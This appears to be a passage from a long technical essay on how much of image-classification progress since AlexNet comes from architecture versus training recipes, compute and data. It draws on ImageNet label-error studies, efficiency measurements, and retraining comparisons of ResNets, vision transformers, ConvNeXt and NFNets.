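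Top-5 error eventually fell more than tenfold, but the drop can't be credited to architecture alone. OpenCodePapers lists a top-5 accuracy of 98.8% for Meta Pseudo Labels, a training method in which one network labels extra pictures for another to learn from. That leaves an error of 1.2%, about a fifteenth of the 18.2% for a single AlexNet.

All these recent scores are for the 50,000 validation images, many of which have the wrong label. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe how seven trained annotators relabelled the whole set, with suggestions from image models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the pictures show objects from more than one class.

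Some mistakes are obvious, like a suspension bridge labelled as a pier, but others would fool most people. One picture labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical American snake. The annotators identified it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

These mistakes make the top scores hard to interpret. If 12% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that always named something actually in the picture could score at most 88%. CoCa scores 91%, so it must give some pictures the same wrong labels as the original annotators did. Presumably it learned to do this from similar mistakes in the training labels.

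The results for EVA-02, the most accurate network that Volkov and colleagues tested, allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. They left out the pictures with no valid class, and EVA-02 got 91.3% of the rest right by the original labels. Correctly labelled pictures can account for at most 88.5 points of that. The other 2.8 points come from wrongly labelled pictures, about a third of all those with wrong labels. Switching to the corrected labels raised the score of GPT-5.4, a language model, by 5.1 points but barely raised EVA-02's, as one would expect if EVA-02 had learned the habits of ImageNet's labellers and GPT-5.4 had not.

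Wrong labels also make the gap between old and new networks look smaller. On the 28,685 pictures with one class and an undisputed label, EVA-02's error is 3.1%. AlexNet's error would be ten times higher if it missed 31% of those pictures. That seems likely, since it misses 43% of the full set, but Volkov and colleagues did not test this. The annotators were not experts on snakes or birds, so some of their corrections may be wrong.

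### How much less compute it takes to match AlexNet

Either a better design or a bigger network can lower the error rate. Hernandez and Brown avoided this problem by fixing the accuracy and measuring how much computation each network needed to reach it. Their target was the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their version of AlexNet.

They trained public copies of well-known networks, mostly with the same settings. Each run lasted up to 90 epochs and adjusted the weights once for every 256 pictures. They counted the epochs each network took to match AlexNet and worked out the training compute from that. Mingxing Tan, one of EfficientNet's designers, supplied the figures for that network. These are the networks that set a new record for efficiency:

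| Network | Epochs needed | Times fewer epochs | Times fewer operations per epoch | Times less compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 24 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The last row can be checked with the usual formula for training compute. AlexNet takes 0.77 billion multiply-and-add steps per picture in this version, and EfficientNet-B0 takes 0.39 billion:

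AlexNet: 0.77 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

EfficientNet-B0: 0.39 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 4 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

AlexNet needed 44 times as much computation to train as this network. The network halves the arithmetic per picture, which accounts for a factor of 2, and learns in 4 epochs what took AlexNet 90, which accounts for the other factor of 22. Most of the saving therefore comes from faster learning, which a comparison of operations per picture would miss. ShuffleNet's advantage, by contrast, comes mostly from less arithmetic per epoch.

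The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold over seven years, halving about every 16 months. In its summary of the work, OpenAI compares this with Moore's law, which it takes to mean that the price of computation halves every two years. At that rate, the same training run would have become about 11 times cheaper over the seven years.

Not every famous design saved compute. VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, needed only 12 epochs to match AlexNet, but each epoch took about ten times as much arithmetic, so it used 38% more compute in total. It eventually reached a higher accuracy, 86.8% top-5 in Hernandez and Brown's run, but it needed more compute than AlexNet at every level of accuracy that AlexNet could reach.

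ResNet-50 used only 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet, a smaller saving than GoogLeNet's, partly because the network is larger than needed for such a low accuracy target. When Hernandez and Brown shrank its depth, width and image size together, following EfficientNet's scaling rule, the compute fell by another factor of 2.1.

A harder target was ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. EfficientNet-B1, the next size up from B0, reached it in 71 epochs, using about a tenth of the compute ResNet-50 had needed. This reduction took about four years.

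The saving in dollars could be much larger and faster. Entrants in the DAWNBench competition cut the price of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. That saving is a poor measure of design because it includes cheaper cloud computing and better use of the hardware.

### How firm the factor of 44 is

Hernandez and Brown's estimate of a 44-fold saving in compute depends on when AlexNet's training stops. By epoch 62, AlexNet had a top-5 accuracy of 78.8%, 0.3 points below its final score. Stopping there would have used a third less compute and reduced the estimated saving to 30-fold.

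The learning-rate schedule matters more. AlexNet's designers cut the learning rate tenfold at intervals during training. With a similar schedule, many later networks matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown then lowered the rate smoothly for every network except AlexNet, and this often made the measured saving 2 to 4 times larger. A network that matches AlexNet in 11 epochs instead of 31 cuts its training compute by a factor of 2.8 with no change to its architecture.

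The final accuracy hardly changed, so the smoother schedule mainly helped the networks learn faster early on. Hernandez and Brown made the change because designers usually tune a network for its final score, not for how soon it passes AlexNet's. The change was reasonable, but some of the 44-fold saving therefore comes from the training schedule rather than the architecture. Using the shorter AlexNet run as the baseline and dividing by another 2 to 4 for the schedule leaves a factor of about 8 to 15. This is only a rough lower range, because Tan trained EfficientNet separately and EfficientNet's saving may not depend on the schedule in the same way.

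Several other choices make the estimate too low. Hernandez and Brown believe that the copy of AlexNet they used had better starting weights than the original, which would have helped the baseline. They tuned the later networks only lightly for this target. They also left out savings from less precise arithmetic and from software that makes better use of GPUs, though an estimate of architecture's contribution should leave those out anyway.

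"Roughly another order of magnitude" is therefore a fair, if somewhat cautious, description of the saving at AlexNet's level of accuracy. The ideas that produced it are harder to identify. Hernandez and Brown credit sparser connections, batch normalization, shortcuts, architecture search and choosing a suitable size. But they ran only a few ablations and relied partly on what each network's designers said had helped, while noting that designers have an incentive to stress what is new.

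Their attempt to remove batch normalization from ShuffleNet shows why such accounting is difficult. The network did not learn at all without it, so on this test batch normalization would get credit for everything ShuffleNet achieved. They suspect that choosing the starting weights more carefully would have fixed the problem, in which case batch normalization would get much less credit.

### Would 50 times the compute rescue an old method?

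Hernandez and Brown treat efficiency gains much like extra hardware when they estimate "effective compute", though a 44-fold saving may not be equivalent to 44 times more hardware. They multiply the 300,000-fold growth in the largest AI training runs between 2012 and 2018 by the 25-fold efficiency gain up to that point, and get 7.5 million. OpenAI compares this to adjusting dollars for inflation, because a given amount of compute could do more in 2019 than in 2012.

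Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objected to this kind of reasoning in a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The forecast assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed task every two to three years. Over the 15 years from 2006, that comes to a factor of about 50, a figure unrelated to Hernandez and Brown's 44. Yudkowsky argued that, if the factor is taken literally, anyone with 50 times the compute should be able to match the best results of 2021 using only methods from 2006.

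He thought this was plainly false. In 2006, by his account, wider networks didn't help much and deeper ones didn't work. His example was the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar competition to predict film ratings. The leading entry in 2007 averaged 107 models, because researchers had no standard way to improve a single model by giving it far more compute.

Yudkowsky understates how much the old methods could do with more compute, as the digit-reading network of Cireşan and colleagues shows, but his objection holds up well for photographs. The plain networks that He and colleagues tested in 2015 got worse with added layers, so fifty times as many layers would hardly have helped.

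Cotra replied in the comments that her estimate imagines a large team of good researchers in a given year, with as much money as they want and two to five years to work, rather than old code run on bigger machines. The compute requirement is the amount they would have to buy to solve the task. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, several years earlier with significantly more compute.

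This answers Yudkowsky, but it makes the multiplier less useful for deciding whether compute was sufficient, because the researchers Cotra imagines can invent new methods. If a team in 2012 had used its enormous compute budget to discover shortcut connections and batch normalization, its success would show that compute helps people find new methods, not that AlexNet only needed to be bigger.

Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that every algorithm has an "effective compute regime", a range in which more compute improves it and beyond which returns diminish steeply. Old and new algorithms may do about equally well with little compute, and the new one's main advantage is that it keeps improving for longer. This fits the image results better than a fixed multiplier does. ResNet's shortcuts made almost no difference at 18 layers, but VGG stopped improving at 19 layers while ResNets kept improving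 up to 152.

A reader in the same discussion asked whether support vector machines (SVMs) could match modern image classifiers, given the same training data and any amount of compute. The contest winners of 2010 and 2011 applied SVMs, which are comparatively simple classifiers, to hand-designed features. Nobody in the thread offered a multiplier for SVMs, and it is hard to see how one could be measured.

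In chess, whether hardware or software seems to have contributed more depends on the level of play used for the comparison. A commenter compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship, with the much later Stockfish 8. Stockfish 8 would have needed about 50 times less spending on compute to win in 1995. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000, so hardware looks like the larger contribution. But if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, software looks far more important, because Fritz can't be scaled up that far.

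Hernandez and Brown acknowledge this weakness and say that their figure of 44 may "strongly underestimate" progress in image classification. Their method measures only the gains made after a system first reaches the target, so it leaves out AlexNet's own advance, even though no earlier system had done what AlexNet did. It also can't measure how much computing power AlexNet would have needed to match EfficientNet. They suggest that new capabilities of this kind could represent a 100-fold gain or more, though this is a guess.

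### Improvements that grow with scale

The disagreement is easier to follow with a more exact definition. Let f(C) be the efficiency multiplier when the old method uses C operations, so that the new method gets the same result with C / f(C). Suppose the old method's error falls as a × C^(−α) and the new method's as b × C^(−β). Setting the two errors equal gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the multiplier is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the multiplier grows with compute. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, for example, f(C) grows as the square root of C, so using 100 times as much compute makes the multiplier ten times larger. If the old method's error stops falling at some level, no finite multiplier exists for errors below that level.

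The most direct tests of this question come from language models rather than image recognition. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network for sequential data. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs, and measured each model's error in predicting the next piece of text.

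The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, gives a factor of about 77 for the same change of architecture.

Most of the smaller improvements saved about the same proportion of compute as scale increased. Gundlach and colleagues found this by taking a modern transformer and reverting the refinements that researchers had made since 2017, such as newer ways of normalizing values and encoding word order. Most of these refinements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. On this evidence, scale-dependent improvements are rare but account for most of the progress at large scale. The estimated total gain over an LSTM is about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360-fold at the budgets of 2023.

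The savings from separate improvements also didn't simply multiply. In a small transformer, the individual savings multiplied to a factor of 21.7 over an LSTM, but the measured saving from all the changes together was a factor of 7.9. This is a reason not to divide Hernandez and Brown's 44 into separate factors for batch normalization, shortcuts and so on.

Gundlach and colleagues add that the rate of progress depends on which method is used as the baseline. Their example is a series of transformers that grow larger but introduce no new methods. All of them use "mixture of experts", a technique in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Their efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

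Even the estimates for language models are uncertain. The experiments were small, so the largest multipliers are extrapolations that are sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's curve. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Several earlier studies found that changing the architecture made little difference to how fast error falls with compute.

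At least one image result points the same way. VGG-11 needs more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, with an efficiency multiplier of about 0.7. At 86.8% top-5 accuracy, which VGG-11 reached and AlexNet did not, the multiplier could be enormous. VGG's deep stacks of small filters came second in the 2014 contest, but the first comparison alone would have been a reason to reject them.

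Hernandez and Brown had worried that their result would depend on the accuracy they chose, and were surprised that it seemed not to. The compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months, and the compute needed to reach ResNet-50's halved every 17 months. However, the first rate measures progress since AlexNet, and the second measures progress since ResNet. Neither rate measures how much compute AlexNet would need to match ResNet-50. In Hernandez and Brown's runs, AlexNet stopped at 79.1%, almost 14 points short of ResNet-50's accuracy.

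## Old and new architectures retrained on equal terms

Papers usually quote an accuracy of about 76% for ResNet-50, which comes from 90 epochs of training with methods close to those of 2015. In 2021, two teams retrained ResNets with newer methods and got much higher accuracy than the published scores. From here on, accuracy means top-1 accuracy on ImageNet unless another test is named.

### A modern recipe for an old network

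The team behind *Revisiting ResNets* took a 200-layer ResNet and added one change at a time.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-200 with the older recipe | 79.0% |
| Learning rate that falls smoothly | 79.3% |
| 350 epochs instead of 90 | 78.8% |
| Averaging the weights over recent steps | 79.1% |
| Label smoothing (training for slightly less than full confidence) | 80.4% |
| Skipping random layers during training | 80.6% |
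| Random sequences of image distortions | 81.0% |
| Dropout before the last layer | 80.7% |
| Weaker weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) | 82.2% |
| SENet's channel-weighting blocks | 82.9% |
| Small changes to the first layers and the shrinking steps | 83.4% |

Only the last two changes alter the architecture. The other eight belong to the training recipe and account for 3.2 of the 4.4 points.

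The effect of each change depends on the changes made before it, so the rows don't show how much each would help on its own. Training nearly four times as long initially made the network worse because it overfitted, and the extra epochs helped only once the team had added its measures against overfitting. Karpathy likewise found that longer training helped the 1989 network only in combination with a newer recipe.

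In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) retrained the smaller ResNet-50 without changing its architecture. Their best recipe, which runs for 600 epochs, raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 80.4%. Some of that gain came from extra compute, because 600 epochs take 6.7 times as many operations as the original 90. But a shorter recipe, with 100 epochs on pictures 160 pixels wide, still reached 78.1%. It took only about 57% of the original's training compute, because a convolutional network's arithmetic grows with the number of pixels. So nearly half of the improvement was possible with less compute than the original training used.

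They then applied the 600-epoch recipe to other networks without adjusting it.

| Network | Multiply-and-add steps per picture | Earlier accuracy | With the 600-epoch recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.8 billion | 69.8% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 billion | 76.1% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-50 with SENet's blocks | 4.1 billion | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.3 billion | 77.6% | 80.5% |
| ResNet-50-D | 4.4 billion | 79.3% | 80.7% |
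| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.4 billion | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 1.0 billion | 80.1% | 80.4% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 4.2 billion | 82.9% | 81.6% |

The published scores of the four 50-layer networks differed by up to 3.2 points, but with the same training recipe they differ by 0.7. SENet's blocks, which had seemed to add 0.6 points to ResNet-50, now subtract 0.4. A ranking of these designs by their published scores would mostly have reflected differences in their training recipes.

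Retraining shrinks EfficientNet's advantage over ResNet but doesn't eliminate it. Tan and Le's smallest network, EfficientNet-B0, slightly beat the original ResNet-50 with about a tenth of the arithmetic. Matching the retrained ResNet-50 takes the larger EfficientNet-B2, which uses about a quarter of ResNet-50's arithmetic. EfficientNet-B4, which uses about as much arithmetic as ResNet-50, originally led it by nearly 7 points, but the lead falls to 2.5 points when each network is trained with its best recipe. Even with a recipe that Wightman and colleagues had tuned for a ResNet, EfficientNet-B0 beats ResNet-18 by 5.5 points with less than a quarter of the arithmetic.

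Even the newer architecture's remaining advantage depends on whether one measures arithmetic or training time. *Revisiting ResNets* compares EfficientNet-B6 with an enlarged ResNet of the same accuracy, 84.0%. The ResNet needs 1.8 times as much arithmetic, yet each training step takes 1.1 seconds on Google's TPU chips, compared with 3.0 seconds for EfficientNet. EfficientNet's separable convolutions do little arithmetic for the amount of data they move, so the chips sit idle much of the time while data travels to and from memory.

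### What a vision transformer leaves out

ResNets and EfficientNets are all convolutional. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google (2020) tried a network without convolution, using the design that already dominated language processing. The network cuts each picture into 196 patches, as Mixer does. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes a list of 768 numbers. A learned layer turns each list into features and adds a second learned list that depends on the patch's position, since the network would otherwise have no record of it. One extra entry, which belongs to no patch, collects information for the final classification.

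Each layer then has two steps, both with shortcuts around them. The first, attention, moves information between patches. From every patch's features the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v, each a list of d numbers. The output for patch i is a weighted average of all the values:

output for i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

If patch i's scores with three patches are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output draws mostly on the first patch. Attention runs several sets of queries, keys and values, called heads, in parallel. In the second step, a small fully connected network processes each patch separately. Mixer has a similar two-step layout, but its weights for combining patches stay fixed after training, while attention computes new ones for every picture.

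Every layer of a convolutional network is built to combine information from neighbouring parts of the picture. In a vision transformer, any patch can use information from any other from the first layer, and the position lists initially contain no information about which patches are adjacent. The design uses the picture's two-dimensional layout only to cut the patches and to adapt a trained network to larger pictures. Some weight sharing remains, because the second step applies the same weights to every patch.

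The network learned much of the missing structure. After training, the position lists of nearby patches resembled one another, as did those of patches in the same row or column. In the early layers, some heads attended only to nearby patches, much like small filters, while others attended to most of the picture. Having no fixed preference for neighbours can also be useful. Walton (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, gives the example of a QR code, where a pixel's neighbours help little in predicting it.

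### How many pictures the transformer needed

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained their transformers on three collections of pictures and then adapted them to ImageNet. With the contest's 1.3 million pictures, the transformers scored a few points below ResNets of similar size, and the large version did worse than the medium one. With 14 million pictures, the large and medium versions were about equal. The larger transformers showed their full advantage and overtook the ResNets only with 303 million pictures from Google's private collection.

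A second experiment trained models on random subsets of the 303 million pictures, with the same settings throughout. A small transformer that runs slightly faster than ResNet-50 did much worse than it with 9 million pictures, but better with 90 million or more. The ResNets levelled off sooner, as the convolutional network did in the Mixer experiments.

One transformer reached 87.76% accuracy after 680 core-days of pre-training on TPU-v3 chips, while the best comparable ResNet took 9,900 core-days to reach 87.54%. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that the optimizer, the schedule and other settings also affect this 15-fold difference in compute. They therefore ran a controlled study, training seven ResNets, six transformers and five hybrids on the 303 million pictures. Averaged over five test sets, the transformers needed 2 to 4 times less compute than the ResNets for the same accuracy. If that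 figure is right, factors other than architecture account for the remaining difference, a factor of roughly four to seven.

Hybrid models, which put a convolutional network in front of a transformer, were slightly better than pure transformers when trained with little compute, but the difference disappeared in larger models. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect convolution's local filters to help at any size.

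### When the recipe decides the winner

Later training recipes removed most of the transformer's disadvantage on small image collections. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about as many weights, using only the contest's training images. They developed the best 300-epoch recipe they could for each network, then trained both networks with both recipes.

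| Network | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network wins when both are trained with its own recipe, so a study that used one recipe for both could favour either network and wouldn't quite compare them on equal terms. Results also vary by chance. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 a hundred times with one recipe, changing only the random numbers, and its accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%. The ResNet's 0.3-point lead in the first column could therefore be luck, but the transformer's 1.2-point lead in the second almost certainly isn't. The transformer's best result is half a point higher than the ResNet's.

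### From ResNet to ConvNeXt, step by step

By 2021 some designers had put locality back into transformers. One of the most successful results was Swin, which restricts attention to small windows of neighbouring patches. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, asked which differences between a ResNet and Swin mattered. They changed a ResNet-50 step by step to resemble Swin, without adding attention, and called the result ConvNeXt. They kept the training recipe fixed after the first step and averaged every later figure over three runs.

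| Step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its older recipe | 76.1% |
| Modern recipe, 300 epochs | 78.8% |
| Larger share of the blocks in the third of four stages | 79.4% |
| First layer that cuts the picture into 4 × 4 patches | 79.5% |
| Depthwise convolutions (one filter per channel) and more channels | 80.5% |
| Blocks that are wide in the middle instead of narrow | 80.6% |
| Depthwise convolution moved to the start of each block | 79.9% |
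| 7 × 7 filters instead of 3 × 3 | 80.6% |
| Smoother version of the rectified unit | 80.6% |
| One such unit per block | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalization layers | 81.4% |
| Normalization within each picture instead of across the mini-batch | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for shrinking the grid | 82.0% |

Swin scores 81.3% at this size. The finished ConvNeXt uses 4.5 billion multiply-and-add steps per picture, the same as Swin and slightly more than ResNet-50, though the count rose and fell along the way. Moving the depthwise convolution, for example, lowered accuracy by 0.7 points but also reduced the arithmetic, which made larger filters practical. Those filters go against VGG's lesson that small ones are best, but a 7 × 7 filter needs much less computation when it covers one channel instead of every channel.

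Liu and colleagues say that researchers had already studied all of the steps separately over the previous decade, but not together. No single architectural step raised accuracy by more than a percentage point.

On these figures, the recipe contributed 2.7 points and the architecture 3.2, but the split depends on how good the recipe is. Wightman and colleagues got 79.8% from an unaltered ResNet-50 in 300 epochs and 80.4% in 600, which would leave only 2.2 or 1.6 points for the architecture. ConvNeXt might also improve with a recipe tuned as carefully, so the architecture could account for somewhat more than that.

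At larger sizes ConvNeXt and Swin are nearly level, scoring 83.1% and 83.0% at the next size up and 83.8% and 83.5% at the one after. Liu and colleagues also built ConvNeXts with the uniform layout of the original vision transformer, which keeps the same grid of patches throughout. They compared these with transformers that needed a similar amount of arithmetic at each of three sizes. The convolutional versions scored 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6%, and the transformers scored 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6%. Attention itself seems to have contributed very little to accuracy on ImageNet.

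### Convolutional networks with billions of pictures

These comparisons used the contest's 1.3 million training pictures, so supporters of transformers could reply that the advantage appears only at much larger scale. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google DeepMind in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They used NFNets, a family of convolutional networks that came out at about the same time as the first vision transformers. They kept the architecture fixed and tuned only simple settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. They pre-trained the networks on a collection of about 4 billion labelled images, using between 400 and 110,000 core hours on TPU-v4 chips.

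The error on held-out pictures from the collection fell as a power of the training compute. After adaptation to ImageNet, the network trained with the most compute scored about the same as transformers trained with similar amounts.

| Network | Type | Pre-training, TPU-v4 core hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
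| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The NFNet reached 90.4% when the team used several altered copies of each picture during adaptation. The comparison isn't perfectly matched. The transformers' scores come from earlier papers that used about 3 billion pictures, and Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' core hours themselves. Core hours also measure time on a particular chip, on which NFNets do better than on other devices.

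Dosovitskiy and colleagues found in 2020 that transformers needed 2 to 4 times less compute than convolutional networks, while Smith and colleagues found in 2023 that they needed no less. The two studies used different convolutional networks. The first used the 2015 ResNet with two small changes, and the second used NFNet, a design from 2021. If a ResNet needs three times as much compute as a transformer, and an NFNet needs the same amount as a transformer, then both studies are right, and designers of convolutional networks had found a threefold saving of their own by 2021. This arithmetic is rough because the studies used different image collections and compute budgets, but it suggests that much of the apparent benefit of attention came from comparing a newer design with an older one. Smith and colleagues complain that many papers on transformers use weak convolutional baselines, typically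 the original ResNet.

Volkov and colleagues also found wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set. Scores near 90% depend partly on reproducing those labels, so two designs could differ more than their scores do.

### What the larger collections contributed

All of the networks scoring around 90% were trained on far more pictures than AlexNet was. In 2017, Chen Sun and colleagues began training convolutional networks on Google's 300 million labelled images to study how the networks improve with more data. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) connects that work to current image models such as SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, which were trained on more than 40 billion pairs of pictures and text.

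ConvNeXt gives a cleaner measure of the gain, because Liu and colleagues trained the same networks with and without 14 million extra pictures.

| Network | Contest pictures only | Pre-trained on 14 million |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 86.6% |

The gain grows from 0.8 points in the smallest network to 2.3 in the largest. For the larger networks, it is as big as the effect of a new architecture or a new recipe. The gain reflects more computation as well as more data, because training for 90 epochs on 14 million pictures processes about 3.3 times as many examples as training for 300 epochs on 1.28 million, and so takes proportionally more computation.

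But extra computation eventually helps less without more pictures. *Revisiting ResNets* trained ResNets of many sizes on the contest pictures alone, and error fell as a power of the amount of computation for the smaller networks but not for the larger ones. Smith and colleagues saw no such break in the trend with 4 billion pictures. The best NFNet without extra data had an accuracy of 86.8%, so pre-training on the 4 billion pictures removed more than a quarter of its errors.

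Which pictures a team chooses matters too. Siméoni and colleagues began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They wanted a network that learns without labels, so they had no captions or categories to sort by. One method grouped similar images and drew evenly from the groups, which kept 1.7 billion. Another searched the pool for images that resembled those in existing research collections. They then trained a network on each selection for the same number of steps:

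| Training pictures | ImageNet | iNaturalist (species of plants and animals) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 84.8% | 70.1% |
| Evenly drawn from groups | 85.4% | 81.3% |
| Similar to research collections | 86.7% | 86.0% |
| Final mixture | 87.2% | 87.0% |

Better selection of training images added 2.4 points on ImageNet and almost 17 on species recognition, with the architecture and the number of training steps unchanged. The final mixture includes ImageNet's own training images, which presumably explains part of the ImageNet gain.

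### Image models of 2025 and 2026

DINOv3, released in August 2025, is a vision transformer with 6.7 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as AlexNet. It trained on 256 GPUs for a million steps of 4,096 pictures each. Siméoni and colleagues call abundant high-quality data and substantial compute the most critical ingredients of leading image models. Walton, whose dissertation is about designing more efficient architectures, also credits the major advances mainly to larger datasets, models and budgets.

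Yet enlarging the model caused it, as training continued, to get worse at segmentation, which means labelling every pixel. The decline began after about 200,000 steps, and by the end the largest model was below its own early level. The features of distant, unrelated patches had become too similar. Siméoni and colleagues corrected this with a new training penalty that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier copy of the network. Accuracy on ImageNet kept rising even as segmentation got worse, so extra compute would have been enough for classification alone.

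They also trained smaller networks, including ConvNeXts, to imitate the large transformer. These convolutional networks got their features partly from a transformer, so it is harder to attribute their results to either family.

The architecture of the large models has changed little. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ViT-5*, point out that SigLIP 2 and Qwen3-VL, a recent model for pictures and text, still use essentially the 2020 transformer. They tested whether five years of refinements, many from language models, would improve it. They built large transformers with the original design, nine published combinations of refinements and their own combination, and tested them on pictures 384 pixels wide. The original design scored lowest, at 84.85%, and theirs highest, at 86.00%.

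That gain is real but small for five years of work, and combining refinements doesn't always add their gains. In a medium-sized model, a learned scaling factor on each block's output raised accuracy from 83.86% to 84.16%. A gated unit, which lets some features switch others off, alone raised it to 83.94%. Using both lowered it to 83.70%. Wang and colleagues suggest that each suppresses features and that together they suppress too many.

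ConvNeXt's large version scored 85.5% in the 2022 paper, only half a percentage point below ViT-5 at the same picture size, with about half the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues did not retrain ConvNeXt, so its training recipe is four years older than ViT-5's.

Differences are also mostly small in matched tests outside ImageNet. Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, trained ResNet-50 and a standard vision transformer to sort 4,000 endoscopy pictures into eight classes. The ResNet got 92.12% right and the transformer 91.70%. A statistical test for equivalence, which is stricter than failing to find a difference, supported a gap of no more than 3 points. The transformer needed 4.3 times as much arithmetic as the ResNet.

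A third network in that study, a small transformer hybrid, did best on the main test, with 95.5%. It lost 9.4 points when the researchers covered an inset that the endoscopy equipment adds to some pictures, so choosing an architecture by its test score would have favored a network that relied on the inset. On pictures from another collection, all three networks fell to between 78% and 80%.

*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compares many convolutional networks and transformers trained only on ImageNet's contest pictures. On objects reduced to fragments, the convolutional networks averaged 32.49% and the transformers 31.24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study of microscope pictures reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026).

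*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) compares networks by how closely their responses match activity in the brain's visual areas, rather than by accuracy. Architecture made a large difference after little pre-training, when a convolutional network modelled on the brain did well and vision transformers lagged. With more pre-training, many architectures reached similar levels, and some transformers moved ahead. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found much the same pattern for accuracy.

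### Good architectures and arbitrary ones

Architecture may still matter despite these results. Smith and colleagues write that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson" and that compute and data are the most important factors, but they limit the claim to a "sensibly designed" model, which they define as one that can represent complicated enough functions and passes stable error signals backwards.

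That condition excludes a lot, but it may not exclude enough. The plain 34-layer network of 2015 had error signals that weren't fading, yet it did worse than a shallower one until its designers added shortcuts. The vision transformer and ConvNeXt both have shortcuts, so a tie between them is not evidence that a network can do without shortcuts.

These comparisons also include only networks whose designs had already worked at a small scale, because nobody spends 110,000 core hours on a design that has failed there. If the best two of ten designs perform equally well, that is very little evidence about the other eight.

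Where researchers have scaled up weaker designs, the gap with stronger ones often remains or grows. The large fully connected network stayed far behind a small ResNet on ImageNet even after pre-training. In language, Gundlach and colleagues found that LSTMs fell further behind transformers as the target got harder, and they cite two earlier estimates of the gap, 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) tested MambaVision, an alternative to the standard vision transformer, as the visual part of systems that answer questions about pictures. Larger pre-training sets or larger pictures did not reliably improve its results and sometimes made them worse.

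Architecture can also change how fast a network improves, as well as where it starts. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) compares convolutional networks and transformers on artificial data with a known structure of parts within parts. The theory predicted that convolutional networks would improve faster, because sharing weights across positions gives them access to stronger statistical patterns, and the experiments matched this prediction. On real photographs, which are messier, the best convolutional networks and transformers seem to improve at about the same rate.

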